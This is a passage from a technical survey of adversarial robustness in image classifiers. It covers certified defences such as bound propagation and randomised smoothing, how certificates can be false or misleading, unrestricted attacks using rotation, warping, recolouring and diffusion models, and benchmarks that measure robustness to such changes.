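| VGG-16 for ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNets for CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| ResNet for TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers for CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The largest network, VGG-16, was the only one with no undecided tasks, so the number of parameters is a poor measure of difficulty. Its tasks range from allowing changes to a single pixel to allowing changes to all 150,528 values, and a small set of allowed changes leaves few units undecided. Ladner and colleagues don't state the size of these changes, so the result doesn't show that anyone can certify VGG-16 at the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255. The transformers are tiny, and their budget was only 1/255, but their operations are harder to bound. For the last three sets, the organisers had removed images that simple bounds could certify,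 so the shares proved would be higher on ordinary test images.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

One set of competition tasks uses six convolutional networks that Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the set, describes as state of the art in certified robustness. The training method, MTL-IBP, uses interval bounds. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, for up to 1,000 seconds per image. The last column gives the highest robust accuracy still possible, counting both the certified images and those that timed out.

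| Dataset and l-infinity budget | Network | Clean (%) | Certified (%) | Out of time (%) | Highest possible (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 | 72.62 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 | 74.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 | 36.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 | 35.92 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 | 30.17 |
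| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 | 32.36 |

At 8/255, certified accuracy is only about three points higher than that of the 2020 network on RobustBench, although clean accuracy is 12 points higher. The best certified network at this budget makes more errors on unaltered images than the adversarially trained record model does under AutoAttack. Someone who needs a proof for each image must therefore accept a much less accurate classifier.

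At 2/255 the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but it may still be more robust, because the verifier left more than twice as many of its images undecided. Across all six networks, the verifier ran out of time on 2,994 images. At 1,000 seconds each, these took almost 35 days of computation.

### Randomised smoothing

Bound propagation needs to know every operation inside the network. Randomised smoothing treats the network as a closed box and works at any size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define a new classifier whose answer is the class that the original network gives most often when someone adds Gaussian noise to the image. Nobody can compute the exact probabilities, so the certificate relies on sampling:

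1. Make 100 noisy copies of the image, with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and classify them. The most frequent class, $A$, becomes the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often $A$ appears.
3. From this count, compute a value $p$ that the true probability of $A$ exceeds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If $p$ is above one half, return $A$ and the l2 radius

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

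where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. Otherwise, abstain.

With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is about 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16. The formula covers the worst case among all networks that return $A$ on 99% of the noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues prove that the worst case is a network with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's perturbation. A perturbation of length $r$ lowers that network's probability of $A$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma)$, which is 91% at a length of 0.5, 63% at 1.0 and 50% at 1.16, where $A$ can lose its majority. For every other network with the same $p$, the probability of $A$ stays at least this high. No larger radius can be proved from $p$ alone.

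The l2 guarantee is much weaker in l-infinity, because converting the radius means dividing it by $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. On CIFAR-10, an l2 radius of 1.16 guarantees an l-infinity radius of only about 5.3/255. On a 224 by 224 ImageNet picture, the same l2 radius guarantees about 0.8/255, a fifth of the usual 4/255 budget.

More noise gives larger radii but hides more of the image. On ImageNet in 2019, noise of 0.25 gave 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. Noise of 1.0 reduced clean accuracy to 44%, and certified accuracy at a radius of 3.0 was 12%. These results required training the original network on noisy images. Larger images stay recognisable under more noise, which partly makes up for the weaker l-infinity guarantee.

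Sampling also limits the radius. If all 100,000 copies receive the same class, $p$ is only $0.001^{1/100{,}000}\approx0.99993$, so the radius can't exceed about $3.8\,\sigma$. Reaching $5\,\sigma$ would take about 24 million copies, even if they all received the same class. In 2019, certifying one image with 100,000 copies took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, and the researchers certified only 500 ImageNet images.

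A deployed system can classify with far fewer copies if it doesn't need to compute a radius. With 100 copies, a prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds, but the system abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% for 10,000 copies. An attacker can make abstention more likely by moving the image, within the certified radius, to a point where $A$ has only a bare majority. The theorem guarantees that the ideal smoothed classifier would still return $A$ there, but the sampled version would often abstain.

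### False proofs

A proof can be wrong for several reasons, and with smoothing a small risk of error is part of the method. At 99.9% confidence, each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of stating too large a radius, so the expected number of false certificates in 10,000 is at most ten. In Cohen and colleagues' method, a stricter confidence level reduces this risk with little loss of certified accuracy.

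Rounding errors can also invalidate a certificate, though this is less obvious. The theory behind a certificate uses real numbers, but a computer stores only a limited number of digits. If a verifier calculates a lowest margin of 0.00000001, the true value may be slightly negative. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) describes a search that exploits such errors to find adversarial examples inside certified radii. It succeeded against linear classifiers, whose exact radius is known, and against a neural network, for which a prominent verifier had returned a more cautious radius. Some of these examples were inside the radius only because software had also rounded the measured size of the perturbation. Less often, the search found examples that were inside it by exact arithmetic. If the certificates were valid, the search would never succeed in either case. The proposed remedy is interval arithmetic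 that rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so that rounding can only make a certificate more cautious.

Verifiers can also contain ordinary programming errors. At VNN-COMP 2026, a correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer in the main track, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers had the AI system Claude Code write it over two months. These counts include invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate's 955 wrong answers, for example, were largely due to a bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples.

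A false proof of robustness comes to light only if someone finds a counterexample. The program ACT claimed proofs for all 200 vision-transformer tasks, while the overall winner could prove only 123. ACT's method may be better, but the designers of these tasks had removed most images for which PGD could find adversarial examples, so a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed. Another set of tasks, SoundnessBench, includes hidden counterexamples so that false proofs can be detected.

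Earlier verification competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a small tolerance, so one program could prove a claim that another had "refuted". Under the 2026 rules, only a counterexample that meets every condition exactly can overturn another program's proof. Unlike an adversarial example, a verifier's report that it has proved a claim usually has to be taken on trust. Ladner and colleagues therefore want verifiers, in the long term, to output their proofs in a form that other programs can check.

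### True proofs about too small a set

A correct certificate can mislead someone who takes it as a sign that the classifier's answer is right. It guarantees only that the classifier gives the same answer throughout a ball around the input it received. If an attacker has already moved that input far from the original image, the classifier may assign the whole ball to the wrong class.

*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) used the Shadow Attack to build misclassified inputs that still receive a robustness certificate. The attack penalises changes in average colour, roughness, and differences between the three colour channels, instead of limiting the perturbation's norm. This produces a large but smooth change, mostly in brightness, that is hard to notice. Against randomised smoothing, the attack raises the probability of a wrong class averaged over 400 noisy copies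 of the image. This probability also determines the certified radius, so a successful attack produces a certificate for the wrong class. The attack found a misclassified version of every test image on which the smoothed classifier had not abstained.

On CIFAR-10 with noise of 0.5, attacked images had an average radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for natural images. Using a large radius as a sign of a correct answer would therefore have favoured the wrong answers. The paper's text reports larger average radii for attacked images across the models tested, but its table shows this for only five of the seven. On ImageNet with noise of 0.5, the average was 0.38 for attacked images and 0.61 for natural ones. The researchers tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes on ImageNet, so a fuller search might have found larger radii.

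As Ghiasi and colleagues stress, none of these certificates is false. The attacked images lie outside the budget, and certified accuracy on a test set remains a valid lower bound because the evaluator starts from unaltered images with known classes. A deployed system doesn't know whether an input has been altered or what its true class is. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) also notes that a certificate can't distinguish a clean input from an adversarial one, and shows that certificates can help an attacker, since a published radius gives a minimum distance to the nearest adversarial example. An attack that used this information found the smallest perturbations 74% more often than comparable attacks.

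More precise arithmetic or more samples can prevent false proofs, but neither stops the Shadow Attack. Enlarging the radius to cover a strong change in brightness would not help either, because the larger radius would also cover changes that alter the true class.

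## Changes without a norm budget

An unrestricted adversarial example is an image that a model misclassifies although people can still tell its true class, and its pixel values may differ from those of an original by any amount. The Shadow Attack produces such images by making large but smooth changes in brightness. Other attacks rotate, bend or recolour an image, or generate a new one.

### A shift by one pixel

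Suppose a white stroke crosses one row of a handwritten digit on a black background. Moving the image one pixel to the right turns

$$(0,0,1,1,1,0,0)\quad\text{into}\quad(0,0,0,1,1,1,0).$$

When a digit's vertical stroke shifts sideways by one pixel, one value in each row falls from 1 to 0 and another rises from 0 to 1. The l-infinity distance is therefore 1, the largest possible, and if the stroke is 20 rows tall, 40 values change and the l2 distance is $\sqrt{40}\approx6.3$. Both distances exceed common budgets for such digits, 0.3 in l-infinity and 2 in l2, yet a person sees the same digit. Photographs have softer edges, but where two neighbouring pixels differ by 0.6, the shift can change a value by that amount, about 19 times the usual CIFAR-10 l-infinity budget of 8/255. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) uses a one-pixel shift as an argument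 against the l2 norm.

An l-infinity budget large enough to allow this shift would permit every possible image, so these attacks need a different rule for which images are valid.

### Imperceptible, natural-looking or unchanged in class

Papers on unrestricted attacks often mix up three properties. A change is imperceptible if a viewer who compares the image with the original sees no difference. An image is natural-looking if a viewer who sees it without the original does not suspect that it was edited or generated. The true class is unchanged if people would give the image the same label as the original.

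An imperceptible change to a natural photograph leaves it looking natural and almost always preserves its class, but a visible change can also do either. A bicycle with a large patch pasted over one wheel is still a bicycle, although anyone can see the patch. A 3 neatly redrawn as an 8 looks natural but has changed class. Only a change of class makes an image useless as evidence against a model. Imperceptibility and a natural look matter if the attacker has to get past a human viewer.

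### Three definitions

The broadest definition comes from Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*. Let $\mathcal O$ be the set of images that look legitimate to people, $o(x)$ the class people give to image $x$, and $f(x)$ the model's answer. The unrestricted adversarial examples are

$$\{x\in\mathcal O : o(x)\ne f(x)\}.$$

Unrestricted adversarial examples include every norm-bounded adversarial example. They also include any ordinary photograph that the model misclassifies, because the definition requires neither an original image nor an attacker.

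*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) defines adversarial examples through the rules of a proposed contest. A model answers "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. An attack succeeds only if all the human judges agree that the image clearly shows one class and the model confidently answers the other. Abstaining on a strange image does not count as an error, but the model may abstain on at most 20% of a private set of ordinary images.

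Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, start from an original image $x$ that has exactly one correct label, which the model gets right. A transformation not defined by a pixel norm produces $x'$, which must meet three conditions:

$$h(x')=h(x),\qquad f(x')\ne h(x'),\qquad |r_{\text{altered}}-r_{\text{real}}|\le\Delta.$$

Here $h(x)$ is the label that people choose most often for $x$, and $r_{\text{altered}}$ and $r_{\text{real}}$ are the average ratings that people give to altered and real images, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to 2 ("definitely real"). The researchers set $\Delta=0.2$, so if real images average 0.9, the altered ones must average between 0.7 and 1.1. They call the condition on ratings imperceptibility, but people rate each image by itself, so the condition tests whether the image looks natural. An attacker could meet it by swapping the original for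 a different, convincing photograph of the same class.

The table applies the definitions to three difficult cases, assuming that the model gives a confident wrong answer each time.

| Case | Song and colleagues | Brown and colleagues | Fazlija and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large visible sticker, with the class still obvious | Counts | Counts | Counts only if the picture looks unedited |
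| A digit that three of five people read as 4 and two as 9, which the model calls 9 | Counts under their majority vote | Does not count | Can count, if the original was clearly a 4 |
| A realistic image generated from random numbers | Counts | Counts | Does not count, because there is no original |

A patch pasted in by software would probably fail the rating condition, while a photograph of a real sticker on a real sign might pass it, because nobody edited the photograph. *Generating Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Three Parameteres* (Naderi, Goli and Kasaei, 2021) uses "unrestricted" for unnoticeable changes as well as visible patches and stickers, which agrees with the two broader definitions.

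The rules of Brown and colleagues give the most reliable evidence of an error in a robustness test, since nobody can dispute the true class, but they require people to judge every image.

### Rotation and translation

The simplest family of attacks has only three settings. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotate an image by an angle $\theta$ and then shift it by $(\delta u,\delta v)$. A pixel at position $(u,v)$, measured from the centre, moves to

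$$\begin{pmatrix}u'\\v'\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta&-\sin\theta\\ \sin\theta&\cos\theta\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}u\\v\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}\delta u\\ \delta v\end{pmatrix}.$$

The attacker chooses the rotation angle and the horizontal and vertical shifts that raise the loss most. To keep the image valid, rotation is limited to 30 degrees and each shift to about 10% of the image size, which is three pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10. A viewer would easily notice a 30-degree rotation but would still recognise the object.

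Engstrom and colleagues compared three ways of searching for harmful shifts and rotations: 200 gradient steps, the worst of ten random choices, and a full grid of 775 combinations (5 × 5 shifts and 31 angles). The table gives the remaining accuracy.

| Model | Clean (%) | Gradient steps (%) | Worst of ten (%) | Grid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 99.31 | 79.84 | 73.32 | 26.02 |
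| MNIST, l-infinity training | 98.65 | 81.23 | 51.18 | 1.20 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 92.62 | 62.69 | 20.13 | 2.80 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity training | 80.21 | 33.24 | 19.38 | 6.02 |

Ten random guesses lowered accuracy more than 200 gradient steps in every row. Within an l-infinity ball, PGD runs from different starting points end at nearly the same loss. As a function of angle and shift, however, the loss has many low local maxima, and on MNIST it also has large flat regions, so a gradient search easily gets stuck. An evaluator who relied on gradients would have reported 81.23% accuracy for a model that grid search reduces to 1.20%. Because there are only three parameters to search, the grid search is close to exhaustive and gives unusually tight upper bounds on worst-case accuracy.

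Training against l-infinity attacks gave little protection against rotations and shifts on CIFAR-10, and it made the MNIST model much weaker against them. Shifts alone reduced accuracy to 89.80% for the ordinary MNIST model and 34.13% for the l-infinity model. Engstrom and colleagues also checked whether the attacks succeed only because part of the object leaves the frame. They added a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture visible, but the attacks still reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 model trained on such images to 6.55% accuracy.

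Training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts for each image reduced this weakness, raising accuracy on the CIFAR-10 grid to 69.17%.

### Bending the image

Xiao and colleagues give every pixel its own displacement. Pixel $i$ of the new image takes its value from a point $(\Delta u_i,\Delta v_i)$ away in the original, and if that point falls between pixels, the attack blends the nearest four. For example, if a pixel has value 0.2 and its right-hand neighbour 0.8, a displacement of a quarter of a pixel to the right gives $0.75\times0.2+0.25\times0.8=0.35$. This movement is too small to see, but it changes the pixel's value by 0.15, almost five times 8/255.

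On a 32 by 32 image the attacker has 2,048 displacements to choose, so a grid is out of the question and gradients are necessary. The attack minimises a logit-difference loss for the target class plus a penalty on uneven movement,

$$\tau\sum_{p}\sum_{q\in N(p)}\sqrt{(\Delta u_p-\Delta u_q)^2+(\Delta v_p-\Delta v_q)^2},$$

where $N(p)$ contains the neighbours of pixel $p$. If every pixel moves by the same amount, the penalty is zero, so a plain shift costs nothing. Movement that differs between neighbours is expensive because it would tear or crumple the picture.

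The attack succeeded on about 99% of images against two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. Against versions of these networks trained with PGD, it succeeded on 49.19% and 31.6%, compared with 22.8% and 14.9% for the FGSM attack. These figures probably understate how well the attack can do, because Xiao and colleagues appear to have made the examples on the ordinary networks and then tested them on the trained ones. When they attacked a blurring defence directly, the success rate rose to nearly 100%.

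Naderi and colleagues again use three adjustable settings, but also allow stretching and changes of perspective. The attack picks three fixed points on the image border, moves each towards the centre by an adjustable factor and warps the image to match. A second network is trained to distinguish warped images from originals, and the attack tries to fool both it and the classifier. This discourages warps that look artificial, although the second network is only a substitute for human judgement.

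### Colour and texture

A colour attack changes hue and leaves shapes in place. SemanticAdv, which Fazlija and colleagues describe as the simplest attack in their study, converts the image to hue, saturation and value, then changes the hue and saturation. It keeps the value, which is the level of the brightest colour channel, so edges between light and dark areas mostly remain. Pure red, (1, 0, 0), can become pure green, (0, 1, 0), which is an l-infinity change of 1.

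More elaborate attacks limit the colours each part of an image can take, because a wall looks plausible in almost any colour but a face or the sky does not. Natural Color Fool divides the image into segments and recolours each one from a distribution of colours found in real scenes. cAdv gives colour hints to an existing colourisation program and adjusts them until the classifier makes a mistake. Texture attacks instead change the surface pattern of an object.

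These rules are meant to keep images looking natural, but they do not guarantee that the true class stays the same. A lemon recoloured as an orange can look entirely natural, but the model would be right to change its prediction.

### Searching inside a generator

Song and colleagues generate images from nothing. They first train a generative adversarial network, in which a generator $G$ learns to turn a list of random numbers $z$ and a class $y$ into a picture of that class. The attacker then searches over $z$ instead of pixels. For a wrong target class $t$, the search minimises

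$$-\log p_f\big(t\mid G(z,y)\big)+\frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\big(|z_i-z_i^0|-\epsilon,\,0\big)-\lambda_2\log p_c\big(y\mid G(z,y)\big).$$

The first term favours pictures that the attacked model $f$ classifies as $t$. The sum keeps $z$ near a random starting point $z^0$, so that different runs give different pictures. The last term favours pictures that a separate classifier $c$ assigns to the intended class $y$, which helps to stop the picture from drifting into class $t$. If $G$ returned photographs from the test set and the attacker could add small noise to them, the method would reduce to an ordinary norm-bounded attack.

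The generator cannot guarantee an image's class, so five people labelled each image and the majority label was used. The reported success rate was 85.2% against the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, compared with 10.4% for the best public norm-bounded attack at the time. Against two networks with certified robustness, the rates were 86.6% and 88.8%. As with the Shadow Attack, the certificates remain valid, because they only limit attacks within an l-infinity budget of 0.1, to success rates of at most 35.0% and 5.8% respectively.

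The success rate of a norm-bounded attack is the share of test images on which it fools the model. In the tests on certified networks, every generated image already fooled the model, so the rate is instead the share that people placed in the intended class. A rate of 88.8% therefore mostly reflects the quality of the generator. The rates for the digit 1 were only 48.3% and 57.3%. The experiment shows that valid failures are easy to find, but it doesn't measure how common they are among realistic digits.

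The failures were also fairly specific to the attacked model. Another adversarially trained network correctly classified 93.7% of the valid images made against the Mądry network.

### Guiding a diffusion model

Since 2023, most new unrestricted attacks have used diffusion models, which produce more realistic pictures. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, explain the idea as sampling from a product of two preferences:

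$$p(x)\ \propto\ e^{-c\,L(x,t)}\cdot e^{-d(x_0,x)}.$$

The first factor is large if the attacked model assigns $x$ to the wrong class $t$, and the second is large if $x$ is close to the original $x_0$ by some measure $d$. Suppose one candidate has loss 0.1 and distance 3, and another has loss 2 and distance 0.5. With $c=1$ the weights are 0.045 and 0.082, so the sampler is more likely to draw the closer image. With $c=5$ they are 0.030 and 0.00003, so it is more likely to draw the one the model misclassifies.

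In practice, a diffusion model that reconstructs the original replaces the distance measure. A typical attack works as follows:

1. Encode the photograph in the model's compressed space and run the denoising backwards for a few steps. This gives a noisy version from which the model can rebuild the photograph.
2. Remove some of the noise, with the original class as the text prompt.
3. Change the result slightly in a direction that lowers the attacked model's loss for a wrong class.
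4. Repeat until no noise is left, then decode the picture.

Each denoising step pulls the image back towards images that are probable under the diffusion model, which keeps it looking natural. The prompt makes the original class more likely but does not guarantee it. Some attacks limit the size of each change in the compressed space, but this does not limit how much the pixels can change.

Current methods differ mainly in how they choose the direction. *ScoreAdv* (2025) uses the attacked model's own gradient after each denoising step. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) introduces APA, which computes gradients on a substitute model and combines them over several steps. NatADiff starts from pure noise and uses a prompt that names both the true class and the wrong one. Chen and colleagues estimate the direction from the probabilities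 that the attacked model returns, without using gradients or a substitute model.

With 720 queries per image, the basic version of the new attack reduced the average accuracy of eleven ImageNet classifiers to 12.1%, compared with 17.7% for the strongest version of APA. Its images were also statistically closer to real ones, with an FID of 59.6 against 72.0. The new attack has an advantage in this comparison because APA does not use the attacked model's outputs.

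Chen and colleagues also strengthen the attack by letting the diffusion model help. If $\epsilon(c)$ is its noise estimate for prompt $c$, and $\epsilon(\varnothing)$ the estimate without a prompt, each step uses

$$\epsilon(\varnothing)+w\,[\epsilon(y)-\epsilon(\varnothing)]+s\,[\epsilon(t)-\epsilon(\varnothing)],$$

where $y$ is the original class and $t$ is the attacked model's second choice. The last term lowered accuracy by a further 4.1 to 15.3 points. However, it asks an image generator to draw something more like class $t$, and the researchers accept that a large $s$ can introduce features of that class. In such cases the classifier's new answer may be partly right. FID cannot detect this, because it takes no account of labels. A second version therefore searches for a small change to the prompt for the original class, which raised FID by at most 0.7.

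### Six attacks on one norm-trained network

Fazlija and colleagues ran three colour attacks and three diffusion attacks on the same ResNet-50, using 2,966 photographs that it classified correctly. They identify this model as the most robust ResNet-50 on RobustBench for ImageNet at an l-infinity budget of 4/255.

| Attack | What it changes | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Hue and saturation | 14.2 |
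| cAdv | Hints to a colouring program | 30.8 |
| Natural Color Fool | Colours of whole segments | 92.2 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion model's compressed image, with its attention maps preserving the layout | 45.2 |
| AdvPP | Samples from the product of preferences above | 8.1 |
| ACA | Compressed image, along directions that keep it natural | 42.8 |

The DiffAttack in this table is unrelated to the method of the same name for testing diffusion purification. Success rates on this one network range from 8.1% to 92.2%, so the term "unrestricted" covers tests of very different difficulty. The low rates are weak evidence of robustness, because the researchers used settings that the attacks' designers had chosen for ResNet-50 models in general, without adapting them to this network. The high rates also need careful interpretation, because participants rated how modified each picture looked but did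 not name its class. ACA's pictures resembled their originals only vaguely, so some of those counted as successes may no longer clearly show the original object.

Colour changes also transfer to defended models. The paper that introduced APA tested SAE, a colour attack, by making examples on an ordinary vision transformer and giving them to twelve defences. The average error rose from 6.91% on unaltered images to 31.13%. For an adversarially trained transformer it rose from 8.4% to 38.9%, and for DiffPure from 15.4% to 39.8%. The paper concludes that defences against norm-bounded attacks remain ineffective against this kind of attack. The defended models still classified about two thirds of the images correctly on average, but the attack never used the defences' gradients, and one that did would probably raise the error further.

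The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) reports a much more extreme result for an earlier diffusion attack that protects the regions most important to the class. It gives a success rate of almost 100% against RobustBench leaders on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CelebA, a face dataset. RobustBench has no CelebA ranking, so this description cannot be right for all three datasets.

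## Measuring robustness to unrestricted changes

Without a norm budget, people have to judge whether an altered image still shows its original class. The possible changes are also too varied for any list of attacks to cover, so a model that withstands rotation and recolouring may still fail when snow hides part of the image.

These two problems distort results in opposite directions. Suppose an attack fools a model on 400 of 1,000 images, but 100 of those 400 no longer show their original class. Counting all 400 as errors gives a robust accuracy of 60%, while counting only the valid ones gives 70%. Leaving out an effective attack makes the model look more robust than it is. A measured value is an upper bound on robust accuracy only if it excludes the invalid images.

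### Human judges

Fazlija and colleagues designed SCOOTER to test whether attacked images pass as real photographs. Participants first take a colour-blindness test, because many unrestricted attacks change colours. They then see six pairs of photographs and must identify the edited one in at least five. Those who pass rate 106 images one at a time, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to 2 ("definitely real"). Fifty are real photographs, 50 come from the attack, and six are attention checks. Anyone who fails two of these checks is excluded. Testing one attack takes about 50 people and costs about £215.

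SCOOTER uses an equivalence test to decide whether an attack is imperceptible. The test starts from the assumption that the average ratings of real and altered images differ by more than 0.2 points, and an attack passes only if the data contradict this. SCOOTER sets the margin at 0.2 because the average rating of real photographs varied by almost that much between random groups of 50 participants. An ordinary significance test looks for a difference, so a study too small to find one could make an obvious attack look imperceptible.

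In all, 346 people rated images from six attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The researchers also had the AI model GPT-4o rate the images on the same scale.

| Attack | Average rating, altered | Average rating, real | Gap | Altered images that GPT-4o rated as modified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 | 89.1 |
| cAdv | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 | 90.2 |
| Natural Color Fool | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 | 94.7 |
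| DiffAttack | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 | 88.7 |
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 | 29.5 |
| ACA | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 | 61.4 |

All six attacks failed the test. AdvPP came closest, but its gap was still more than five times the permitted 0.2. The main results are averages, so they don't show what share of the altered images people noticed. GPT-4o's percentages are a poor substitute, because the model missed most of AdvPP's changes, while people on average rated those images as modified.

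Viewers in everyday life would probably notice less, because the participants knew that some images had been edited and had just read a description of the typical signs. The attacked network was also robust to small changes, so the attacks may have needed more visible changes than they would against an ordinary network.

SCOOTER measures how hard it is for people to notice an attack's changes, not how robust a model is. Participants did not name the objects they saw, and there were too few ratings to judge single images. Natural Color Fool succeeded on about 2,700 images, which received only 3,050 ratings. A robustness test would need several people to name the class of each image on which an attack succeeded.

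Automatic measures of image quality can't yet replace human judges. A combined score from eight such measures ranked Natural Color Fool first, although people found its changes the most obvious. TOPIQ correlated best with people's ratings of individual images, but the correlation was rarely above 0.3.

### The bird-or-bicycle contest

In the contest that Brown and colleagues proposed, defenders publish their models and code, and attackers may submit any image, including an ordinary photograph. At least three people examine each submission, and all must be certain that it shows a bird and no bicycle, or a bicycle and no bird. The object must also be complete, unobstructed and large enough to fill half the picture, and it can't be a toy or a drawing. These rules prevent disputes about the true class but exclude many realistic pictures, such as a bicycle partly hidden by a parked car.

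One confident error on a valid image breaks a defence. The first defence to survive 90 days would win half of the prize money.

This rule is much stricter than a test of average accuracy. A model that errs on one valid image in a million would lose if an attacker found that image. But the rule is lenient about abstaining, which doesn't count as an error, so a model can survive by abstaining on everything unusual. A win would show that attackers had found no confident errors, but the model might recognise few altered images. A win would be stronger evidence if many skilled attackers had tried and the prize was large.

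The organisers planned a warm-up with three fixed attacks, two of them norm-bounded and one that rotates and shifts the image. To show the limits of a fixed test, they built a worthless defence that stops both norm-bounded attacks by adding random noise to the image and returning only 0 or 1 for each class. The noise disrupts the attack that follows the boundary between classes, and the 0 or 1 outputs leave the other attack no gradient to estimate. The main contest would let attackers design a new attack for each defence, which should expose such tricks. The paper reports no winner, so it provides no evidence that any defence could last 90 days.

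### The 2021 attack competition

Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*, describe a contest that ranked attacks instead of defences. About 100 teams took part. In each of the first two stages, they altered 5,000 ImageNet photographs to fool hidden networks, and a program computed

$$100\times S\times\sqrt{1-\frac{\min(\mathrm{FID},200)}{200}}\times\sqrt{1-2(\ell-0.2)}.$$

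Here $S$ is the success rate, and FID compares the statistics of the altered and original images. The last term uses $\ell$, the LPIPS distance clipped to the range from 0.2 to 0.7. LPIPS is a learned measure of how different two images look. With a success rate of 80%, an FID of 20 and an LPIPS distance of 0.3, the score is $80\times0.949\times0.894\approx68$. Without the LPIPS term, a team could have submitted unrelated pictures known to fool classifiers.

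In the final stage, five people compared each successful image with its original. An image scored nothing if most of them thought its meaning had changed. Otherwise, it earned up to one point for quality. The rules list quality level 1 as the best, but the formula gives more points for higher levels, so the organisers presumably reversed the scale.

The winning team scored 2,210 of a possible 5,000 points. The first-stage machine scores were a poor guide to the final ranking. Among the top five teams, the one with the lowest success rate and machine score in that stage came second, and the one with the highest came fourth.

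The winners used ordinary l-infinity perturbations. They made adversarial examples on a group of public networks, using the smallest of seven budgets, from 4 to 64 brightness levels, at which the examples also fooled a separate group. This made sense because images were compared with their originals, which rewards small changes. The competition therefore provides little evidence about the large, visible changes it was meant to explore. It also provides little evidence about defences, because the targets were standard networks with simple preprocessing such as blurring.

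### Attacks kept out of training

A defence can look strong because its designers tested it with the same attack they trained it against. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed ImageNet-UA, a benchmark whose attacks defenders should not use in training. Its first version has six attacks. One is bounded in the l1 norm, one bends the image, and one changes the frequency values that JPEG compression stores. The others add fog, snow or a striped texture called Gabor noise.

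For each attack $A$, the benchmark measures a model's accuracy at six strengths $\varepsilon_k$ and divides by what adversarial training against that very attack can achieve:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{accuracy of the model}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{best accuracy after training on }A\,(A,\varepsilon_k)}.$$

If a model's accuracies at six attack strengths add up to 240 and the best accuracies add up to 400, its score is 60. Dividing by the best accuracies makes weak and strong attacks comparable. Testing six strengths matters because one l2-trained model seemed to resist bending at small strengths but failed at larger ones.

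On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, training against larger l-infinity budgets helped against unseen attacks only up to a point. The average score over the six unseen attacks was 42.3 for training at 4/255, 42.2 at 8/255, 37.5 at 16/255 and 31.8 at 32/255, but the score against l-infinity attacks rose from 72.1 at 4/255 to 88.1 at 32/255. The best l2-trained model averaged 50.7 on the unseen attacks.

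A later version of the paper with the same title, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), has 19 attacks, eight of which form the main test:

- Wood overlays rings like those in timber.
- Glitch shifts the colour channels within horizontal bars.
- Kaleidoscope adds coloured polygons.
- Pixel makes parts of the image coarser.
- JPEG, Elastic (which bends the image), Snow and Gabor come from the first version.

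Each attack runs PGD on the settings of its effect instead of the pixels. For Snow, these settings are the brightness values of individual snowflakes. The paper reports a human study to check whether the standard strength preserves the class.

The new score, UA2, is the average accuracy over the eight attacks. The last column of the table gives each model's accuracy under the attack that lowered it most.

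| Model | Clean (%) | l-infinity, 4/255 (%) | UA2 (%) | Worst of the eight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 | 14.2 |
| ViT-base, l-infinity training | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 | 8.1 |
| ConvNeXt-base, l-infinity training | 76.1 | 58.0 | 22.3 | 2.5 |
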